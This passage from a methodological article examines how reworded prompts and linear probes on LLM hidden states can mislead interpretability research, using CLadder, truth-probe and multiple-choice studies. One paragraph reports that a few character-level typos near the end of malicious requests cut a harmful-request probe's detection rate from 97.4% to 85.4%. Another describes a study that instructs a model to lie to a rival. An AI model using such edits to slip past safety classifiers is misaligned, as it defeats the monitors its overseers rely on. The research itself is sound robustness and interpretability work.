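If deleted nouns cause the errors, models should fail more often on questions that lose more nouns, and they do. For each question that at least two models had answered correctly in the original wording, Yu and Zhou calculated a flip rate, the share of models that were right on the original and wrong on the reworded version. On e-CARE it was 20.9% with up to two nouns replaced (only 15 questions), 21.8% with three or four, 30.9% with five to seven and 36.9% with eight or more. On CRASS it rose from 29.5% to 45.4% and then levelled off. The correlations are weak (0.15 on e-CARE and 0.23 on CRASS).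 Yu and Zhou describe the result as compatible with models relying on familiar words, but it is equally compatible with each replacement removing more of the information needed to answer the question.

The largest wording gaps therefore occur on the two benchmarks where the edit most likely deleted the answer, while the benchmark with the cleaner edit shows hardly any gap in Yu's larger samples. This makes it harder to learn about a model's internals from these pairs.

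### The reply about grammar

Yu and Zhou acknowledge that their edit sometimes produces "mildly ungrammatical phrases" when a variable's name is a gerund such as "drinking". They argue that grammar cannot be the main cause of the gap, because the gap is concentrated in particular types of question and topic and disappears with invented names.

This reply is not convincing. Questions about average treatment effects take the form "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of...", which often contains a gerund, so broken phrases would also concentrate there. Invented names are not English gerunds, so replacing them should break few phrases, and that would make the gap vanish too. The reply describes the problem as one of style, but the edit removed a link in the coffee question's meaning. The edit causes no such loss when the names are plain nouns, as in the alarm question. Yu and Zhou could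 settle this by reporting the gap separately for questions with and without gerunds, or by writing "people who do X2" in the premises and "doing X2" in the question.

The choice of placeholder also matters. Yu tried four sets of placeholders on the same 200 CLadder questions. Before any training, Qwen2.5-14B had a gap of 1.0 point with words like "foo" and "bar", 3.5 with X1 and X2, and 8.5 with VAR_A and VAR_B. Each set replaces the same names, so the differences must come from the placeholders themselves or from chance, which has a considerable effect with 200 questions.

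To address this kind of uncertainty, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose in *Compared to What?* that every targeted edit be compared with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of tokens, with a paired bootstrap on the difference. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of bias. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical prompts with this method, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. For the placeholder rewording, the fair comparison would be an edit that changes as many tokens and deletes nothing.

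### What other rewordings can delete

Renaming is safest where names carry no knowledge. For example, a proof about n remains valid if n is renamed "walnutVioletTerrace" throughout. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) renames the variables in advanced mathematics problems, with new names ranging from helpful phrases to random strings. It leaves constants such as π unchanged, and a program rejects any new name that the problem already uses, so two quantities can't end up with the same name.

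Format changes should remove the least information. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) rewrites "60%" as "60 percent" in school mathematics problems, also swaps the characters' names, and discards any pair that becomes ambiguous. Padding is cleaner still, because it only adds characters, such as quotation marks or blank lines at the ends of a prompt, and so removes none of the information needed to answer. Romanou and colleagues found that the most damaging padding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 21.6 points across six benchmarks, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. A large gap of this kind is more useful than the one on CRASS for finding out what goes wrong inside a model.

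Typos usually preserve a prompt's content, although a typo in a number can change the problem. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check 100 examples of each kind of edit on each benchmark, and three experts checked smaller samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and merged words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the cases. Some studies of "noise" alter prompts more heavily. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) scrambles letters and then deletes some words, which may remove content outright.

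A paraphrase can lose a qualification or change a quantity without looking wrong. To guard against this, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) forbids negations, keeps the answer options in their original order and validates the results. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) makes the paraphrasing model list every word it substituted, so a reader can check each one. A paraphrase can also make a question easier. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases caused almost no loss for most open models, and suggest that the language model that wrote them may have standardised the language.

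Translating a prompt into another language and back gives the writer the least control. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, translate each prompt through two randomly chosen languages before returning to English. They chose this method because even people find it difficult to write several prompts with exactly the same intent. But the result depends on which languages are used. More distant languages cause more drift, so *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates rewordings, uses the distance of the intermediate language to control the amount of drift.

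In all these cases the original prompt is complete and the edit may damage it. The vague prompts that Pecher and colleagues tested, such as a film review with no request to judge its sentiment, were incomplete from the start. Models gave the label words probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the answer depended on which of two tiny numbers was larger, and it is unsurprising that it changed with the wording. Adding two solved examples per label fixed this more reliably than adding clear instructions, which lowered accuracy for every model on a news classification task. When both prompts omit the task, a difference between their results is not evidence that the rewording removed information. The CLadder prompts state the permitted answers, so they mostly avoid this problem, except where they don't specify the causal graph.

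### A checklist for matched prompts

Before opening the model, a researcher can check the following.

- Can an independent solver answer from the reworded prompt alone? The solver may be a person, a program or a stronger model, but must not see the original, because anyone who knows the original will fill in the missing words without noticing. The solver should be free to reply that the text does not determine the answer. A correct derivation shows that the text suffices, while a failure may only mean that the solver is weak, so the same solver should also try the original.
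- Could a different original, with a different correct answer, produce the same reworded prompt? One such case, like the plate and the cushion, proves that the edit deletes something essential.
- Did the edit replace every form of each name, verbs included, and give different things different placeholders?
- Does the original itself state the task, the permitted answers and every assumption behind the official answer?
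- Is accuracy on the original prompts well above chance? If not, a gap near zero means very little.
- How large is the gap for a harmless edit that changes about as many tokens?
- Does the interval come from resampling questions in pairs, and does the gap persist on a larger sample?

Researchers should remove questions that fail either of the first two checks before training a probe. If this removes most of a benchmark's gap, the edit caused that part of the gap, and there is little left to explain by examining the model's hidden states.

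## Testing a probe from one wording on the other

If the text of a reworded prompt still determines the answer, a model's mistake must come from how it processes that text. One way to examine this processing with little compute is to train a probe on hidden states from original prompts, then test it without retraining on hidden states from reworded prompts. The probe's accuracy on the reworded prompts is called probe transfer.

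### Running the test

The researcher first picks a property that has the same value in both wordings. For the alarm question, this could be whether the alarm is more likely to ring than to stay silent.

The next choice is which token and layer to read. Most studies use the last token of the prompt, because only that position can draw on every other token. The best layer depends on the property being probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models to separate true statements from false ones. Truth became decodable in early to middle layers for simple facts about cities, and much later for arithmetic. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B (4 to 10), a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of that kind, but it reversed true and false when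 the statements contained "not".

The researcher should choose the layer without looking at results on the reworded prompts, or the test will favour whichever layer happens to transfer best. For example, Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, trained a probe on CLadder and tested it on the two parts of another causal benchmark. Its accuracy was 84% and 91% at layer 24, but only 51% and 61% at layer 16. They report both layers and say they picked layer 24 after seeing the transfer results.

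The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it estimates the probability that the property holds as

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b sets the threshold. Training minimises the average log loss on the original prompts plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small. The penalty is needed because each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so an unpenalised linear probe trained on 1,000 questions can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. Its accuracy on the training questions is therefore uninformative.

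The researcher then tests the probe on original prompts that were not used to train it and on reworded versions of the same questions. Because both tests use the same questions, a drop in accuracy doesn't come from harder questions.

The questions should be split into training and test sets before the wordings are paired, so that both versions of a question end up in the same set. Otherwise the probe could be trained on the original alarm question and tested on the reworded one. In the four models for which Yu reports it, the average cosine similarity between the two versions' states at the decision token in the final layer is 0.96 to 0.99 before retraining, which corresponds to an angle of about 8° to 16°. A probe that had memorised a label for each training question could therefore score well by matching the reworded question to the original. CLadder may need a stricter split, because many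 of its questions share a story. If the story gives away the label, all questions about it belong in the same set.

### What the score has to beat

The simplest baseline is to guess the most common label every time. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict from one model's hidden states whether that model would answer correctly, then tested them on other models. Average accuracy was 66%, compared with 55% when they shuffled the labels and 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Shuffled labels can give too low a baseline because random guesses spread over two unequal classes are right less often than always guessing the more common one.

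Control tasks are a stricter check because they test whether the probe can memorise arbitrary labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for probes that identify parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high score on the real tags is weak evidence about the hidden states, because the network could learn nearly any tags from them.

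The control task should assign random labels according to whatever the probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different points in a chain of reasoning, where a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. Its control task therefore gives all the states at one position the same random label. Ding and Zhang gave each combination of cause and effect a random label. Their control probes averaged 64% to 69% instead of 50%, probably because 13 of the 31 combinations occurred in both training and test questions. The real probes did about 30 to 36 points better.

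A probe tested across wordings should also be compared with a baseline classifier trained only on the words of the prompt. If the baseline transfers as well as the probe, the probe may be relying on words that the two wordings share. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives some reason for this concern. Its probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed a words-only baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. To measure what the hidden state adds, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline features together with the hidden state and another on the baseline features together with zeros, then subtract the second score from the first.

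### High and low transfer

If the probe beats all these baselines and is about equally accurate on both wordings, the model still encodes the property after the rewording, and in much the same way. This rules out the loss of that property at that layer and position.

Low transfer accuracy is ambiguous because it falls to 50% in the toy model's erased, rotated and shifted cases. The AUC can identify the shifted case. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The shift adds the same constant to every score, which doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays at 1 even though accuracy falls to 50%. In the erased and rotated cases both measures are at chance, so distinguishing them requires a new probe.

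Accuracy far below chance is not a sign of information loss, because the probe would be accurate if its output were reversed. Accuracy was this low on the negated statements about cities.

The toy rotation is 90°, and smaller rotations do much less damage. If the direction that carries the signal turns by an angle θ, the old probe still picks up cos θ of the signal, which is 82% at 35°. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that further training of four base models rotated the direction for harmful requests by up to 35°, but probes from the base models kept a similar AUC. However, a probe threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

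Paraphrasing can be much more damaging. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a linear honesty probe trained on TruthfulQA questions. Across five model architectures, its AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Swapping individual words was enough to cause the drop. Either information loss or rotation could explain this, but a constant shift can't.

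In another case, the information was clearly still present despite low transfer. Ding and Zhang put the same causal questions into five templates, including a passive one and a Chinese one, and tested each template's probe on the other four. Probes scored at least 96% on the template they were trained on, but averaged 67% on the others. Transfer also depended on the direction. The probe trained on the original template scored 84% on the passive one, but the probe trained on the passive template scored only 50% on the original.

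Four of the twenty transfers scored exactly 50.0%. Each question has a twin with cause and effect swapped, so the two labels should be equally common. A probe that gave every question the same label would therefore score exactly 50%. This suggests a constant shift in at least some of the four, which the AUC could confirm.

### When the probe fails and the model doesn't

A probe that reads one token can be more fragile than the model it reads. In *Latent Undertow*, an ICML workshop paper, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters in 100 ordinary prompts with their neighbours on the keyboard. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the hidden state at the edited token turned by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, while its length hardly changed.

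The effect was local, and the change fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A typo ten tokens before the last token of the user's message rotated Llama-3.1-8B's state at that last token by only 4.7°, compared with 34.6° between two different prompts. Replacing a final question mark with a slash, one token away, rotated it by 26.4°.

David and colleagues then trained a linear probe on this last token to identify malicious requests, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probe detected 97.4% of the malicious ones. After an average of 3.3 character edits per prompt, mostly near the end, it detected 85.4%. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so the probe still ranked prompts well, but many malicious ones fell below the threshold.

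The same edits usually did not change the substance of Llama's response. Typos in a request for a phishing email turned the state by 31.6°, but Llama refused in exactly the same words. Another language model judged that Llama had understood the request in the same way for 98% to 100% of the mistyped prompts, and that its response was equivalent for 82%. The other 18% weaken the argument because some of the requests the probe missed may be among them, and David and colleagues do not compare the probe's errors with Llama's responses prompt by prompt.

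The information survived the typos, but the first probe read a token too close to them. The best evidence is that adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, and training and testing the linear probe at the end of that text, reduced the loss to 0.6 points. A small neural network reading the original token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe had lost there.

In the alarm question, about eight tokens ("overall? Answer (yes or no):") separate the last placeholder from the end of the prompt. If placeholders behave like typos, the local disturbance has mostly faded by the decision token, so a difference that remains there is more likely to be something the model has carried forward. However, the alarm question contains many replacements rather than one.

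### Decodable but not used

The opposite can happen too, with a probe finding information that the model doesn't use for its answer, as in the rotated toy state.

Ding and Zhang report a similar result on CLadder. They used 80 questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained on ordinary CLadder questions recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least about 97% of the time in every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but fail to express it. However, they acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the format of the question, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from the format.

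To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. Usama and Chang removed the directions their correctness probes relied on most. This changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on problems most of the models could solve. Switching off a single attention head changed up to 63% of answers in one small model, so the answers were not simply hard to change.

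They infer that the models encode correctness without using it. That may be right, but the probes were only about 3 points better than a constant guess, so there was little decodable information to remove. The models may also hold the same information in other directions. And a model can answer without predicting whether it will be right.

A model can also use information only partially. Ding and Zhang removed one direction from a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B and compared the model's output probabilities for 30 questions and their twins with cause and effect swapped. The difference between the twins shrank by 96%, whereas removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the model was using this direction to distinguish the twins. But pushing the state along it changed accuracy by no more than 2.5 points, which is too small to detect with 80 questions.

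### A probe for the story's names

In Yu's transfer test, the probe predicts the variable names. It chooses among twelve classes: the eleven most frequent names and "other" for the rest. Yu trains a separate probe at each layer on the decision token's state for original prompts, then tests it on reworded prompts, where the edit has removed the names. The table shows the final-layer results before any retraining, next to the wording gap on the 200 held-out CLadder questions.

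| Model | Probe transfer | Wording gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.615 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.480 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.590 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.585 | −2.0 |

With 200 questions, each transfer figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The model with the lowest transfer has the largest gap. Either explanation could account for that, and four models are too few to establish a pattern.

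The figures look high compared with one in twelve, or 8.3%, but that baseline is right only if the classes are equally common, and an "other" class is often the largest. Yu plots the probe's accuracy by layer but does not give the largest class's share in the text or tables. If "other" covered 60% of the questions, a probe that always chose it would score higher than the figures for all three Qwen models.

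The text and tables also omit the probe's accuracy on held-out original prompts. If it was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B, the drop to 0.480 means the rewording changed a lot. If it was 0.50, the rewording changed almost nothing, and the names were already hard to decode. The second case is quite possible, because the final layer at the decision token mainly has to produce "yes" or "no", which requires little information about the word "alarm". Yu also doesn't say whether the probe was trained on the original versions of its test questions, which could have raised its score.

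Even with these numbers, the label would be a problem, because leftover words such as "ringing" still identify the story. Yu's label depends almost entirely on word identity, like the labels Hewitt and Liang used in their control tasks to discount what a probe learns from word identity alone.

The names also don't determine the answer. If the alarm rang with probability 40% instead of 76% when set, it would ring about 37% of the time overall, and the correct answer would change from "no" to "yes" while the name label stayed the same. A hidden state could also lose all trace of the alarm and still contain the three percentages. Therefore, neither high nor low transfer for the names shows whether the model has kept what it needs to calculate the answer.

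Two points support Yu's choice to base the label on the story. If models answer these questions from word associations, as Yu and Zhou argue, then the story is part of what they need. And Yu mainly uses the probe to check whether retraining strips story content from the reworded prompts, so such a label makes sense.

### Labels closer to the answer

A better label for diagnosing the wording gap would be one that the answer depends on but the surrounding words don't reveal. One candidate is which of two stated probabilities is larger, such as the 76% and 26% in the alarm question. When a question asks whether an action makes an outcome more likely, this comparison is often enough to answer it. Swapping the two figures reverses the label without changing any words, so a researcher can make both labels equally common within every story. A classifier that sees the words but not the numbers would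 then be right only 50% of the time. The test questions should use pairs of numbers that don't occur in training, or the probe could memorise them.

Another candidate is whether the alarm is more likely to ring than to stay silent. This differs from the yes-or-no answer because some questions ask whether ringing is more likely and others whether it is less likely. Let c be +1 if ringing is more likely and −1 if it is less likely, and let q be +1 if the question says "more" and −1 if it says "less". With +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the correct answer is

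y = c × q.

The toy model's item-dependent state holds c and q in separate coordinates. A linear probe can't recover y from it, but linear probes recover c and q perfectly. A researcher should therefore test all three labels. If the probes for c and q transfer to the reworded prompts but the probe for y doesn't, the model has kept both ingredients of the answer and may have failed only to combine them. The probe for y alone couldn't distinguish this from information loss.

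## Training a new probe on the reworded prompts

When a probe trained on original prompts fails on reworded ones, the hidden states may have lost the property it was trained to detect, or they may encode it differently. To find out which, a researcher can train a new probe on some of the reworded prompts and test it on others. Because this within-wording probe is trained and tested on reworded prompts, it can learn whatever encoding the model uses after the edit. If it succeeds, the model still encodes the property, but differently. If it also fails, probes of that type can't extract the property from that layer and position.

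Negated statements are a clear case of different encoding. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues reversed true and false on them, but new probes trained on negated statements were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that flips when "not" appears explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements explained about 10%. The old probe had mostly learned the direction that flips.

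*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* reports that its honesty probe fell almost to chance on paraphrased questions, and concludes that the probe's direction is tied to the phrasing of the training questions. That conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't show whether another direction would have worked on the paraphrases. The study had 106 paraphrased questions of each type, which is enough to test a probe but few to train one.

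### Reading the two scores together

In the table below, the old probe scores 95% on held-out original prompts, and chance is 50%. The numbers are invented.

| | New probe accurate | New probe inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe transfers | Transfer 93%, new probe 94%: the model encodes the property in much the same way | Transfer 93%, new probe 60%: something went wrong in training the new probe |
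| Old probe does not transfer | Transfer 55%, new probe 93%: the model encodes the property differently | Transfer 55%, new probe 57%: probes of this type can't extract the property |

The toy model's rotated and shifted states belong in the "differently" cell. The erased state belongs in the "can't extract" cell. If the probes are linear, the item-dependent state belongs there too.

Real results often fall between the cells, so it helps to split the loss. Let A₀₀ be the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on original prompts, A₁₁ the accuracy of one trained and tested on reworded prompts, and A₀₁ the transfer accuracy. Then

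A₀₀ − A₀₁ = (A₀₀ − A₁₁) + (A₁₁ − A₀₁).

The term A₀₀ − A₁₁ is the drop in what a probe of this type can extract, and A₁₁ − A₀₁ is the loss from using the old probe on the new encoding. In the "differently" cell, 2 of the 40 points lost in transfer come from the first term and 38 from the second. In the "can't extract" cell, 38 come from the first and 2 from the second.

The split is fair only if both probes are trained on the same number of questions. The researcher should also choose the best layer separately for each wording, because an awkward wording may merely delay the computation by a few layers.

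No result should fall in the cell with high transfer and an inaccurate new probe. The old probe is one of the classifiers that training could have produced, so the best possible new probe is at least as accurate as the old one on reworded prompts. If the new probe does worse than the old one, it may have had too few training examples, or it may have learned something else that matched the label in the training data.

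In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) deliberately produced the second problem. Llama-3.1-8B received a secret bit and an instruction to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to predict the bit using only conversations with allies, where the answer the model should give is always the true bit. For one wording of the instruction, a new probe and a probe carried over from another wording were both perfect on held-out ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, the carried-over probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the new probe had an AUC of 0.080. The new probe had learned something closer to the prescribed answer than to the truth.

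Probes for the correct answer to CLadder questions carry a similar risk. If the model answers most of the training questions correctly, a probe can score well by reading the answer the model is about to give. The probe will then repeat the model's mistakes, and a researcher may interpret the probe's errors as information loss.

Training only on the model's mistakes causes the opposite error. When the model gets a yes-or-no question wrong, the correct answer is always the reverse of its own, so a probe can score 100% by detecting the model's answer and reversing it. It is safer to train on all the reworded questions and report accuracy separately for those the model got wrong.

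### How powerful should the probe be?

A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, may succeed where a new linear probe failed, as it would on the item-dependent state. The hidden state then contains at least the information needed to work out the answer, but combining that information may be the step the model failed to carry out.

This problem arises in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). Its probes recovered the true result of arithmetic problems with more than 90% accuracy, about as well as they recovered the result the model would give. The paper suggests that the model may encode the right result but fail to output it, or that the probes may extract the two numbers and learn to do the arithmetic themselves. Accuracy rose steadily with depth, which suggests that the model's layers do some of the arithmetic, but later layers could also only be putting the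 two numbers into a form that is easier for a probe to combine.

One check is to train the same type of probe on a much earlier layer, or directly on the numbers in the question. If it does equally well there, its success at the later layer is weak evidence that the model computed the answer. Another check is to use a probe too simple to compute the answer itself. A linear probe can't multiply the c and q of a CLadder question, so if it recovers the answer on questions that vary both, and has no shortcut, the model has probably combined them.

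Even a fairly powerful probe can miss information that the model uses. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites Nadaf's study of function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. In 5 of 72 task-model combinations, these vectors steered the output even though the logit lens, a trained version of it, and a two-layer probe all failed to decode the answer.

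### Truth in unfamiliar text

Haller and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence that rewording reduces what new probes can extract. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. True-False consists of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, contain multiple-choice questions, which they turned into statements by joining each question to one of its options.

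They altered the statements in several ways:

- one to five random character edits as typos
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters
- negation, which also reverses the correct label
- the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have")
- machine translation into French and Spanish

For each altered dataset, they trained a linear probe and a three-layer network on the hidden state at the statement's last token, and tested them on other statements altered in the same way. To measure the model's own judgement as well, they gave it six solved examples, asked it to label each statement (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and used p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) as the score.

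They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is only a proxy for how rare such text was in training. For OLMo, whose training data is public, perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the statements' six-token sequences occurred in that data.

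On unmodified True-False statements, both probes and the model's own judgement had an AUC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three AUCs fell as perplexity rose, with fitted slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes (the text and tables differ on which is which) and −0.64 for the model's own judgement. On MMLU, the network's slope was −1.76.

The network's AUC also declined when Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in the ordinary benchmark. It started higher but fell at least as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. They conclude that brittle knowledge probably plays a key part in brittle benchmark scores, though they don't rule out other causes.

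Negation was an exception because it changed neither perplexity nor the new probes' AUC. Earlier work had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues attribute that failure to the trained probe rather than the model's representation, which agrees with Poulis and colleagues' findings. Translation was also an exception because it sharply lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity.

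### Should the probe be new?

Haller and colleagues argue that testing an old probe on new data "tells us nothing about how generally the LLM can deploy its knowledge". They have a point, because a probe trained only on tidy statements may fail on typos that the model handles easily. The negation result is an example of a transfer failure that would have misled a researcher.

But a new probe doesn't measure what the model can use either, because nobody retrains the model's remaining layers for each new wording. Those layers are a fixed decoder, like the old probe, but they were trained on a much wider variety of text, including typos, odd word orders and other languages. An old probe will therefore often understate what the model can use, while a new one may find information that no later part of the model can read. Diagnosing a misreading therefore requires both the transfer test and the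 new probe, along with the model's own answers.

### How much was really lost?

Some of the decline may come from changes in what the text says. A single typo can turn Iran into Iraq, and five edits to a short statement can hit the one or two words that decide whether it is true. Machine translation can also change the truth of a statement while the label stays the same, which might explain why translation did more damage than expected from its perplexity. Yoda's word order is safer because it keeps all the words. The independent-solver check for matched prompts could show how much of the decline is unrelated to the model being probed.

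The token and layer that the probes use also matter. David and colleagues found the largest disturbance close to an edit, and with a stray mark every five characters, the last token of a statement is always close to one. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the unmodified statements and kept it for the altered ones. If an alteration delayed the computation, the truth of the statement might have been easier to extract from a later layer.

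The slopes are also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with one predictor a fully standardised slope is a correlation, which can't go below −1. The MMLU slope does, so it must be on some other scale, and we can't tell from it how far the AUC fell. If the slopes are per unit of perplexity, the same loss of AUC will look steeper for a model with lower perplexity on all the text. This could partly explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama appears the least robust model on True-False, with a slope of −1.53 for the network.

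A flat slope can also mislead. For Gemma-3-4B, none of the network's four slopes differs clearly from zero, which could mean either that the model's representations are robust or that the probe worked poorly from the start. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes because the probe's AUC on it was only 0.59 before any alteration.

None of this eliminates the decline, and it would be surprising if typos and strange punctuation had no effect on a model. The decline shows a loss of usable information for two types of probe at one position, not erasure, which injectivity almost rules out.

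The model's own judgements show that the information these probes can use differs from what the model can use. The model's judgement fell faster than either probe in both Llama-3.1-8B and the 3-billion-parameter version (in the latter, −0.71 for the judgement, compared with −0.45 and −0.49 for the probes). There could therefore be a read-out failure as well as a loss of information. Negation fits that pattern best, because it lowered the AUC of the model's judgement but not that of the probes.

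In other models, the order was reversed. The slope for the 70-billion-parameter Llama's own judgement was −0.37, compared with −0.98 for the linear probe and −1.53 for the network. If all three started from similarly high AUCs, the model could still use information that the probes could no longer find. That is possible because the model gave its judgement after the statement, with six examples to guide it, while the probes read the statement's last token.

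Gentler rewordings reduce a probe's performance less. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions, with right and wrong answers, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an internet comment. The clinical and internet versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions. Across four models, linear probes trained on the textbook style averaged an AUC of 0.775 on new questions in that style and 0.095 less on the other styles.

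The loss is about a third of the probe's advantage over chance (0.275), though Mishra and colleagues call this largely robust. They also used the test questions to pick the best layer for each style, which makes the result look better than it is. With other ways of choosing the layer, the loss ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

A probe trained on all four styles regained 0.061 of the 0.095 lost. Most of the loss therefore came from the old probe, and the hidden states account for at most the remaining 0.034. Their share may be smaller, because only a quarter of the mixed probe's training data came from each style and it had to use a single direction for all four. A small neural network trained on the textbook style gained only 0.037 over the linear probe, so a more complicated encoding explains little.

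A new probe's accuracy can also change even when a rewording neither adds nor removes relevant information. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, trained new probes for toxicity, sentiment, topic and logical inference on texts in 26 templates. Some templates stated the task being probed, some stated another task, and five put random words before the text, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" They expected relevant instructions to make the labels easier to decode, but found no consistent pattern across models and datasets.

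On toxic comments and film reviews, nearly any added text, including the random words, improved the probes for BERT, while probes for GPT-2 did worse. Random words contain no information about whether a film review is positive, so the improvement must come from how BERT arranged information it already had. These are small, older models, and most of the probes used an average over all tokens rather than the decision token. Still, a small drop in probe accuracy should be compared with the change caused by a harmless edit, just as a small wording gap should be.

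### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

The best evidence for misreading is a new probe that finds the correct answer in the same hidden state from which the model produces a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, give the formal reason. By the data processing inequality, a probe's output f(T) can't contain more information about the correct answer Y than the hidden state T does. For the model's answer Ŷ, this gives

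I(T; Y) − I(Ŷ; Y) ≥ I(f(T); Y) − I(Ŷ; Y).

If the right-hand side is positive, the state contains information that the model's answer leaves out. Showing this requires only a probe that beats the model, not a measurement of everything the state contains.

Karim and colleagues gave models a value for KEY1, such as "apple", inserted filler text, gave KEY2 another value, and then asked for KEY1. Qwen2.5-3B often answered with a wrong value. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Reversing the model's answer would not have helped the probe, because there were around fifty possible values. But this experiment varied the distance between the fact and the question, not the wording.

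In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, 4,241 school science questions with two to five options, and took the most probable option letter as its answer. Then they added "Let me think step by step." to the end of each prompt and read the letter again before the model could write any reasoning. They trained a separate linear probe for each version of the prompt.

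| | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 80.76% | 45.48% | 35.28 |
| New linear probe | 84.27% | 78.94% | 5.33 |

The probes lost only 5.33 points, while the model lost 35.28. The gap between them therefore grew by 29.95 points, which measures how much worse the model's read-out became relative to a decoder fitted to the new prompts.

This comparison is unusually clean because the new probe and the model's own decoder differ only in their weights. At the last layer, the model chooses a letter by applying one fixed row of weights per letter to the hidden state, and the probe has the same form. Both were applied to the same vectors, and only the fixed decoder failed, as in the "differently" cell of the table. A linear probe this small is also unlikely to have computed the answers to the science questions itself.

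The model's errors support the same conclusion. With the options shuffled, it picked the first one 93.54% of the time. When Li and colleagues let it write out its reasoning before answering, it scored 75.24%. Retraining only the final projection raised its score when answering immediately to 70.90%, without changing the layers that produce the hidden state.

The result is less general than it looks, because the added sentence is an instruction to reason, but the scoring leaves no room for reasoning. A model about to write "First" is unlikely to be preparing an answer letter. The alarm question ends with a request for "yes or no", so this mismatch should not affect it. The effect also varied a lot: the same model lost 54 points on questions about diagrams but gained 6 on another benchmark, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, another vision-language model, lost only 3 points on the science questions that came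 with images.

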